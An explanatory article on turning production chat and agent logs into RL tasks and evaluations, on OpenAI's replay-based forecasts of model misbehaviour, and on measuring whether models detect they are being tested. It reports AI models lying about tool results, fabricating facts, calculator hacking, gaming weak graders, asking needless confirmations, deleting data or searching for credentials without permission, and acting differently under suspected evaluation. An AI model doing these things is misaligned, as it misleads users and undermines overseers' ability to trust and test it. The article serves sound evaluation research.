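# Building reinforcement-learning tasks and evaluations from real production usage data

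## How logged use of an AI system becomes a test or a training task

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of what people ask and what the assistants do in reply. Engineers call these records production data because they come from a system in live use. A developer can turn a record into a test by giving the same request to a newer model and scoring the response. The developer can also turn it into a task for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts the task many times while an algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Tasks made from production data are attractive because they should resemble the work a model will meet after release. To make one, the developer filters the data, removes private details, rebuilds the files around the request and attaches a score, and these routine steps determine whether the task still resembles that work.

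### What the logs hold

A chat log contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Most logs are short. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to their release. Roughly 67% had two user turns or fewer, and in 3% the user sent only a greeting.

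Agents leave much longer records. An agent is a model that uses tools, for instance to read files or run commands, and its log includes each tool call and its result. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. The log format in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) also includes human interventions and costs.

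Production data also includes users' reactions. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes tracking whether an agent's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The main thing missing from a log is the environment around the conversation, such as the files the agent never opened or a web page as it was at the time.

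### Why developers want tasks from real use

Hand-written tests cover too little of what users ask for. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, JetBrains, 2026) compares 4,782 real agent sessions with SWE-Bench Pro, a public coding test built from reported software issues. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the test, but well under half of what users ask for in real sessions of three or more messages. The other requests are to explain code, plan or review a change, or run something. A language model assigned these labels, and three such models agreed on only 76.1% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for labelling noise to explain. Slinko and colleagues also found that three public collections of coding sessions differed from their own data and from one another, so a test can be realistic for one product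 but not for another.

The wording differs as well. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, a test suite from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Its median task description runs to 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in the comparison, while the median solution changes 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10. Real requests, in other words, are vaguer and bigger. (Cursor's engineers are not typical customers, of course.)

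Test writers also favour difficult or severe cases. These suit a stress test but can't be used to estimate how often something goes wrong in ordinary use, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out. Taking prompts from logs does not by itself remove this bias. One of OpenAI's standard safety tests, Challenging Prompts, consists entirely of production prompts, but OpenAI chose them because they had made earlier models misbehave.

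Models can often tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in three ways in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They asked a separate model call to classify a transcript as real use or a test. They also had a monitor search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for explicit remarks about being evaluated for alignment. Finally, they searched the same reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any thinking about the oversight process. The classification measure shows only that a transcript contains detectable cues, since a model may be able to spot a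 test when asked but never consider the matter otherwise. Traditional tests often had crude cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

A more practical motive is to replace tests that have become too easy. In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI reported that recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests. It planned to stop publishing results on that set and to report instead on a harder set of conversations that are representative of production data. OpenAI had introduced the harder set with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

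### From a log to a scored task

Maria Keller, an invented bookkeeper for a bakery supplier, asks the assistant in her spreadsheet program to fix the first-quarter total in cell D14, which looks too low. The cell contains =SUM(D2:D9), but the sales run down to row 13. The assistant reads the column, writes =SUM(D2:D13) and reports the fix. Keller replies that the average in D15 has the same problem.

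The developer first decides which traffic is eligible. Keller's settings must allow this use of her data, and her request must suit the purpose. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, and requests made through the programming interface. For technical reasons, they also left out every conversation with a file attachment, so they would have excluded Keller's request if she had uploaded her workbook to ChatGPT. Filters for automatically scored tests are narrower. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, used a language model to sort developers' requests into seventeen types and kept only those it could check by running code. It also removed requests that cited the finished code change by its number, because an agent could have looked up the answer.

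The developer then draws a sample from what remains. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly, which preserves the mix of ordinary and odd requests. Because they sampled turns rather than conversations, a long conversation has more chances to appear in the sample. Keller's conversation has two user turns, so it has two chances.

The next step is de-identification, which means removing or replacing details that could show whose data a record is. Surrogates, which are invented but plausible names, replace Keller's name and the customer names in column A. A name that appears in both the message and the workbook must get the same surrogate in both places, or the task won't make sense. The sales figures are harder to handle because they might identify the firm, but changing them also changes the correct total.

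The developer then cuts the conversation at the point where a model should respond again. The part before the cut is called the prefix, and generating a new response to a fixed prefix, usually with a different model, is called resampling. If the cut falls after Keller's opening message, the candidate model (the unreleased model under test) starts fresh. If it falls after her second message, the prefix includes the older model's tool calls and its repair of D14, and the candidate has to continue from work it did not do. RL researchers call the model that chooses the actions the policy, so a prefix containing another model's actions is off-policy. Resampling from this prefix can't show whether the candidate would have noticed the faulty average itself. Jha and colleagues avoided the issue in their case study by taking only conversations with a single request. Williams and colleagues accepted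 it and generated one response per prefix, because they had seen no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The tools and files have to return to their earlier state. In Keller's workbook, that means putting =SUM(D2:D9) back into D14. Jha and colleagues did much the same with code. They reversed the accepted change in the current codebase and left everything else alone, because Meta's old build tools expire and nobody can rerun them. Environment fidelity is how closely such a replay matches the live product, including the harness, the software around a model that supplies its system prompt, tools and reminders. Cursor runs a shadow copy of its backend so that the tools in training behave like those in the product. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says one reason for doing this is that a model can sometimes detect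 that it is running in a fake environment.

The task also needs a grader, which is a program, model or person that scores the response. Weak graders are easy to write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that creates an empty Excel file and passes because the grader checks only that a file exists. A decent grader for Keller's request would recalculate the sheet, compare D14 with the true sum and confirm that no other cell had changed. It would also change a figure in row 12 and check that the total updates. This catches an assistant that typed in the right number instead of repairing the formula. A safety test might use the same prefix with a different grader that checks whether the assistant claimed a fix it never made.

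The developer then runs the candidate, preferably more than once. Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each on 132 tasks, and the top three finished within about one percentage point of one another, which was less than the variation between runs.

The last step is to compare the scores with later use. In OpenAI's procedure, Deployment Simulation, the developer fixes the graders before release and applies the same ones to live traffic afterwards. Cursor checks its rankings against measurements from the live product, according to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. Without such a check, a developer knows that the task came from real use but has no evidence that scores on it predict anything about real use.

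### Replayed tests, rewritten tests and training tasks

The steps above produce a replayed test that keeps Keller's words, except where surrogates replaced them. The phrasing is still bad and context is still missing. Jha and colleagues found that developers' real prompts refer to internal tool names and earlier code changes without explaining them, which is rare in public benchmarks.

A developer can instead rewrite the request and keep only the underlying problem. The new version might use a hardware shop's stock list with a sum that leaves out the last four rows. Rewriting protects privacy better and makes it easier to supply everything the task needs, but the wording and surrounding detail now come from whoever rewrote the request. In an example from advertising software, *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026) describes "problem shapes" taken partly from anonymized patterns in customer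 traffic and partly from product teams' requests. Experts reviewed the shapes, and other models then generated the candidate conversations, so the result is far from anything a customer typed.

An RL task, whether replayed or rewritten, needs more setup than a test. *UI-Mate* (2026) states the minimum as a starting state, a finished state known to be reachable, and a checking program that scores the start 0 and the finish 1. Keller's broken workbook must score 0 and the repaired one 1. The environment must also reset so that each of the model's many attempts begins from the same state. This is easy with a workbook, which can be copied, but harder with a live shopping app, where a model trying things out might place an order. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built resettable imitations of 50 apps from 1,570 recorded sessions. The sessions show people using the apps without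 AI, but tasks built from agent logs also need environments that can be reset.

It is also hard to get enough tasks. Jha and colleagues began with tens of thousands of code changes and ended with 132 tasks, but RL typically needs thousands. And no rebuilt environment includes Keller, who could have said which quarter she meant. Jackson and colleagues consider the user much harder to simulate than the computer, so Cursor also trains directly on live use.

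### How a model learns from scored attempts

In a common form of RL for language models, the model attempts one task several times and the grader gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then compares the attempts with one another. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

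Suppose the model tries Keller's task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the model were better at spreadsheets and succeeded 99% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts succeed would be 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every reward would then equal the mean, so the numerator of every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the attempts. Very hard tasks have the same problem. At a 2% success rate, all eight attempts fail about 85% of the time. At a 50% success rate, the chance of eight identical results is below 1%.

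Developers select tasks that the model solves only some of the time. *MintAct* (2026), which describes a model for operating computers, sampled eight attempts per task and kept tasks with mixed results, favouring those near a 50% success rate. Wang and colleagues checked whether the reward varied across four attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for an article published by the research group Epoch AI, heard that buyers want a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Such a low threshold can work with that many attempts because a task with a 2% success rate produces at least one success in 64 attempts about 73% of the time.

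A representative sample of logged traffic includes many requests that a current model handles every time, which are no use for RL. But removing them makes the tasks less representative of real use, which is the reason for using logs. Cursor compromised by building its training mix around the most common uses, then giving harder tasks more weight in later stages.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in reward, and Cursor dropped it. Suppose all eight attempts repair the formula, but one is slightly long-winded and gets a reward of 0.99 instead of 1. With the division, its advantage is about −2.65, the same as if it had failed outright while the other seven succeeded. Without the division, the advantage is about −0.009 for the long-winded attempt and −0.875 for the failed one, which better reflects how much worse each is than the other seven.

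### What "production RL environments" means

In AI labs, "production RL environments" can mean the environments in a lab's main training runs, as opposed to its small experiments, and the phrase often has nothing to do with production data. Cursor uses "production" this way when it describes the "production training job" for its Composer 2 model. Barber and Denain found that specialist start-ups, data vendors and labs' in-house teams build such environments, and they single out companies like Cursor as able to base tasks on user data. One of their examples is an imitation of Excel, a kind of environment that can support hundreds of tasks. Contractors could write all of those tasks, and a lab could use them in its largest training run, even if none came from a request by someone like Keller.

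## Forecasts made from replayed conversations and checked after release

OpenAI has published the most thorough check on whether replayed logs predict later behaviour. Williams and colleagues replayed old ChatGPT conversations with newer models, estimated how often those models would misbehave, and compared the estimates with what happened after release. In a forum post about the work, they argued that safety tests "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

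Williams and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013), by Léon Bottou and colleagues, as a precedent for this idea. That paper used online advertising as its example. Changing a live learning system is an intervention, so one can ask what would have happened if the same people had used a different system in the same circumstances. Deployment Simulation keeps the circumstances fixed by reusing the prefix and changes only the model that replies. It can't supply the user's next message, because nobody knows how Maria Keller would have answered the new model's reply.

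### The five steps

The developer samples prefixes from recent conversations with the current model, and the candidate model writes one reply to each. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the developer adds anything important to the list. The developer then chooses a grader for each item and measures how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's live traffic.

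Williams and colleagues write X→Y for replies by model X to prefixes from model Y's logs. Their forecast for GPT-5.4 is 5.4→5.2 because no general-purpose GPT-5.3 model of the same kind came between the two. After release, they check whether the list missed an important behaviour, whether each listed behaviour became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. About 200,000 conversations came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The other 700,000 came from GPT-5.4's live traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026 and were used to check forecasts. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

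The list had 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to work in the background, and one was reasoning about being in an evaluation. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in both the replayed and the live conversations, so comparing the two can't reveal a mistake that this grader makes equally often in both.

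### Scoring a forecast of something rare

GPT-5.4's live rates ran from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies. On numbers this small, a difference in percentage points always looks negligible, so Williams and colleagues mostly use a ratio. For a forecast rate $r_1$ and a live rate $r_2$, the multiplicative error is

$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

If the true rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2.

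If a sample contains no cases, the ratio of the rates is either zero or undefined. The researchers therefore estimate the rate for $K$ cases in $N$ replies as $(K+\frac{1}{2})/(N+1)$, a correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. For 200,000 replies, this raises the rate from 0 to 0.25 per 100,000 when there are no cases, and only from 25 to 25.25 when there are 50.

For statistical tests they use a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood, here divided by the sample size:

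$$\text{NLL}(p) = -\left[\frac{K}{N}\ln p + \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The score rises as the observed count becomes less probable under the forecast $p$. Forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a rate above or below their actual estimate.

GPT-5.2's live rate of hate, for example, was 17.9 per 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's logs, the rate was 25.1, which became the forecast. GPT-5.4's live rate after release was 39.0. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.55 (39.0/25.1), but assuming no change would have given an estimate too low by a factor of 2.18 (39.0/17.9).

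When $K/N$ is 0.00039, the negative log-likelihood is 0.003484 for the forecast of 0.000251 and 0.003544 for the old rate of 0.000179. The forecast is better by only 0.00006 because nearly every reply is free of hate, and both forecasts give those replies a probability close to 1.

### Predicting the direction of change

For a release decision, the simplest useful forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with a baseline, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test. If a new model gives more unsafe answers on that test than the old one, the baseline forecast is that the behaviour will become more common.

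Nine behaviours had matching challenging prompts, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Replay's one miss was sexual content, which was forecast to fall between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

The details make replay's lead over the Challenging Prompts baseline less impressive. Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the challenging prompts, so the baseline forecast no change and the researchers counted it as wrong. Replay predicted the direction correctly all three times, but a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to only about two cases in 200,000. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the baseline in 7. In the 14 comparisons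 with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the baseline 9 times.

Replay has the advantage of needing no special prompts for each behaviour. Across all 20 behaviours, including those without a Challenging Prompts set, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

It also produces a rate directly, which Challenging Prompts can't do because OpenAI selected the prompts for difficulty. To get a rate from them, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour,

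$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the share of unsafe answers to the challenging prompts and $q$ is the live rate. Each line had only three points, from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Such a line is unreliable when the unsafe share approaches zero. On non-violent wrongdoing, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the challenging prompts, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.2. The forecast from the line was 0.7 per 100,000 and the forecast from replay was 12.0. The live rate was 11.4. Replay was closer for six of the nine behaviours.

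### Was replay better than assuming no change?

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This forecast turned out to be the harder baseline to beat. The table gives Williams and colleagues' rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 behaviours, along with errors calculated from those rates.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live | Forecast error | Error if assuming no change |
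|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

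The first row shows the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer who saw that forecast before release would have had good reason to investigate.

The overall accuracy figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5, and Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. But some of these behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and a behaviour that is common in one model is usually common in the next, so even a crude forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates unchanged. Both methods have a median error of about 1.5, but the worst error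 is 21 for replay and about 5 for the reused rates.

Replay's forecasts were also more often too low than too high, which is the more worrying kind of error. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high, and the forecast for violent wrongdoing matched the live rate to the first decimal place.

The formal test led to the same conclusion. Replay had the lower log-likelihood score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues used a sign-flip test to check whether the average difference could have arisen by chance. If two methods are equally good, the difference between them on each behaviour could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test runs through every combination of signs, about a million for 20 behaviours, and calculates the share that would favour replay at least as much as the real result did. That share,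 the p-value, was 0.66, so the test gives no evidence that replay is better.

It also isn't strong evidence that the two are equal, because a few common behaviours dominate the average. Replay did worse by 0.000996 on fabricated facts and 0.000570 on calculator hacking, and better by 0.000974 on lying about tools. It also did better on extremism, but that affected the average less than a fortieth as much as any of these. Even without calculator hacking, replay would still be slightly behind.

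Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where the live rate changed a lot. Its forecast was closer to the outcome than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to know about these large changes, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much. A developer sees only that a forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, it differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. Replay was closer to the outcome for four of them, and the old rate for the other four.

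One reason is that replay consistently misestimates the rates of some behaviours. Replaying conversations with GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, although its live rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 therefore suggests a large fall when compared with GPT-5.2's live rate, but almost no change when compared with its replay rate. A developer could multiply GPT-5.2's live rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's replay rate to GPT-5.2's. For harassment this gives about 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's eventual live rate of 63.4. The tests of direction already benefit from comparing replays.

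### From registration to publication

Preregistration means publicly filing predictions and tests before looking at the results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, but the forecasts and the data behind them changed during the process.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against old rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| First forecasts, 6 March 2026 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
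| Revised forecasts, 20 April 2026 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They kept the same behaviours, measurement period and tests, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, but too late to inform the release.

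After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error that registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like far worse predictors than they were. Correcting this number alone changes the average from favouring replay to favouring the old rates.

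The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers nine behaviours, so there are only 512 combinations of signs. Before the corrections, 3 of them favoured replay at least as much as the observed result did. Afterwards 24 did, giving p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory, although it is below the usual 0.05 threshold. They're right, even though both corrections worked against their own method, because a p-value has its ordinary meaning only if researchers settle the analysis before they see the outcomes. The first forecasts, the only ones filed before release, did not significantly beat either baseline.

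OpenAI also published some forecasts when it released the model. For harassment, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the true rate to be lower because other safeguards also act on what users receive, but the live rate was 63.4. The revised forecast, from a more realistic replay, was 36.5, which was further off than the original, so the added realism did not improve every estimate.

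OpenAI used these numbers mainly to look for serious deterioration, and said it would have investigated if it had found more. This is more modest than predicting exact rates, and the evidence on large changes supports it better.

### Calculator hacking

The old rates can't predict a behaviour that no earlier model had. GPT-5.1 introduced one that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. If Keller asked for the total of ten invoices, the model might type the sum into the browser tool and present this step as research. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted.

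According to Williams and colleagues, the audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. They established this afterwards, so the result shows that the replies contained the behaviour and that the audit could detect it, but not that the audit had stopped or changed a release. Calculator hacking was also the easiest kind of case, since it was the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1. Still, the result shows that a new failure can appear in replies to old conversations that contain no trace of it. Sheahan and Carroll found calculator hacking at a similar rate when GPT-5.1 answered public chats from 2023 and 2024.

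For GPT-5.4, the same behaviour produced the study's worst forecast. The live rate for GPT-5.2 was 11.0 per 100,000. The replay forecast was a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the miss, because a sample of 200,000 replies should contain about 70 cases at a rate of 35.2, while a forecast of 1.7 corresponds to about three.

### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because its environment differs from the live product. It can also go wrong because the old prefixes differ from the conversations that the new model will actually have. Once GPT-5.4 was live, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own logs. If $r(5.4)$ is the live rate, then

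$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)} = \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right compares live and replayed replies from the same model and traffic, so it measures environment fidelity. The second compares two replays that differ only in their prefixes. It reflects changes in what users ask and the effect of having GPT-5.2 write the earlier assistant turns in the old prefixes. The two factors can partly cancel, for instance if the environment makes a rate too low and the old prefixes make it too high.

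The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this, but the study contains no new ChatGPT forecast to show how much the fix helps.

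This is better than the reverse, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what people will ask next month. Before releasing a new model, a developer can also catch some of these problems by replaying the current model on that model's own logs and comparing the result with the known live rate. This check would have been useful for harassment, where GPT-5.2's replayed rate was a third below its live rate and GPT-5.4's forecast then also fell short.

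The small effect of old prefixes may not carry over to other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same chat product, and users had little reason to change their habits when the model changed. Even so, rates varied from week to week under a single model, and Williams and colleagues now think sampling only the most recent traffic might have been better.

### How rare a new behaviour could the audit find?

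The third registered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at or above about 2.86 cases per 100,000 replies. The audit of live traffic found none. The threshold depends on the sample size and on how many cases the audit requires.

Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would discover any new behaviour with at least 10 cases in the sample. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 produces an average of 700,000 × 0.0000286, or 20 cases. The actual number varies around 20, and the chance that it falls below 10 is approximately

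$$e^{-20}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{20^k}{k!} \approx 0.005$$

or 0.5%. They also assumed that there would be no more than ten new kinds of behaviour. Even if there were ten, each exactly at the threshold, the chance that any of them would produce fewer than 10 cases is at most ten times 0.5%, or 5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result assumes that the audit always catches a behaviour that appears in at least 10 cases. The only evidence for this is one success, with calculator hacking. If the audit noticed only one case in four and needed to notice 10 to recognise a pattern, the threshold would be four times as high, at about 11 per 100,000.

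The calculation also applies to the check after release, which used a sample of 700,000. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, the rate would have to be about 10 per 100,000 to produce the same 20 cases. The replay is therefore three and a half times less sensitive than the later check, although only the replay could delay a release.

For behaviours already on the list, OpenAI gives a lower limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages. That is close to the lowest rate a sample of 200,000 messages could detect, because such a sample would contain one case on average and none about 37% of the time.

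### What the replays leave out

Some of the most serious harms are far rarer than this. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which trouble is likely, then correcting for the imbalance. If risky conversations are 100 times as common in the sample as in real use, each failure among them counts for a hundredth as much in the estimate. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable conversations for safety evaluation. A rate computed from such a selection would need the same correction. Selective sampling doesn't help with failures that old conversations can't trigger.

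New product features create this problem. If a release gives the model access to users' email, no old prefix contains an inbox for it to misuse. World events and seasonal changes also alter what people ask, though usually less abruptly. The researchers say their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities suddenly expand. The rates also don't cover traffic that the study left out, such as conversations with file attachments.

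Simulating only one reply per prefix is a further simplification, because a new model may take a conversation in a different direction from the old one, and users may change how they write as they get to know it. Williams and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments that led them to stop at one reply. Emotional reliance seems a natural place to look for such effects, since dependence tends to build up over a conversation, and the live rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast. The published results don't show whether longer simulations would have narrowed that gap or whether the replay environment caused it.

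### Comparing two models on the same replay

OpenAI has since used replay for a somewhat easier job. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, in which another model simulated the tools. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continued from every prefix. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

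Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a split this uneven would be very unlikely, since 34 is almost four standard deviations below half of the 107 flags. Astra also received milder flags on fewer tasks (13.62%, compared with 19.46% for Sol), although it was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

Comparing the models this way avoids the hardest part of the GPT-5.4 study, which was predicting a live rate. If the replay environment halves the rate for both models, the ratio between them stays the same. OpenAI therefore treats the result as an extra signal about internal use rather than a measure of safety for outside customers. But the ratio is reliable only if the environment affects both models alike, and mentions of being tested appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's.

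## Side-by-side tests of whether models can tell such tasks from real use

Researchers who use replayed conversations to forecast a model's behavior assume that it responds to a replay as it would to a live user. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. Researchers can't observe suspicion directly, so they use four indirect measures, which often give conflicting results.

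### Four measures of evaluation awareness

The easiest way to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested is to search its chain of thought for remarks about it, but this misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5, yet unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone tracking only the remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling.

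The choice of monitor also matters. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' ratings of spoken suspicion in 65 transcripts with a person's ratings. The rank correlation with the person's ratings was 0.82 for Claude Opus 5 but only 0.25 for GPT-5.4.

A researcher can instead ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, although the question may make the model suspect that it does. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on awareness, and prompted recognition as closer to an upper bound. The two measures can differ widely. Williams and colleagues examined about 300 runs of a test in which GPT-5.2 had to verify a long document. A second copy of the model classed every run as a test, but the researchers' monitors detected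 no reasoning about evaluation or oversight in any of them.

A model's answers to direct questions about realism also depend on how suspicious it is in general. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts for realism from 0 to 10. The ratings clustered around a few values, and the model sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

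The realism win rate gets around this by forcing a choice. A judge model sees one test transcript and one real transcript, learns that exactly one is real, and ranks them by realism. The researchers repeat this with $N$ real transcripts $d_1, \dots, d_N$. For a test transcript $e$, the win rate is

$$W(e) = \frac{\text{number of } d_i \text{ that the judge ranks as less realistic than } e}{N}$$

The score is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for real use, so 0% means it identifies the test every time and 50% means it can't tell the two apart. Because the judge has to pick one of the two, a general tendency to label everything a test affects the result less.

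The result depends on which real transcripts are in the comparison. If they all show routine programming, the judge can just pick the transcript with higher stakes. Kissane and colleagues therefore also used a mixed set of ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations involving misuse or harmful requests, and ten with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. They also tried hiding one test among many real transcripts, but gave this up partly because the judge could look for the odd one out, such as a transcript much longer than the rest.

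Probes use the activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. For layer $\ell$, the probe's direction is the average difference

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a_\ell(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\right]$$

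where $a_\ell(x)$ is the activation at the end of prompt $x$. The researchers rescale this direction to length 1 and take its dot product with the activation for a new prompt. A higher score means that the prompt looks more like real use.

In all six open models tested, the best layer separated WildChat prompts from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that a randomly chosen real prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen benchmark prompt more than 70% of the time. But the scores correlated only weakly with suspicion expressed in the models' outputs, with rank correlations below 0.19 in absolute value. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs expressed no suspicion.

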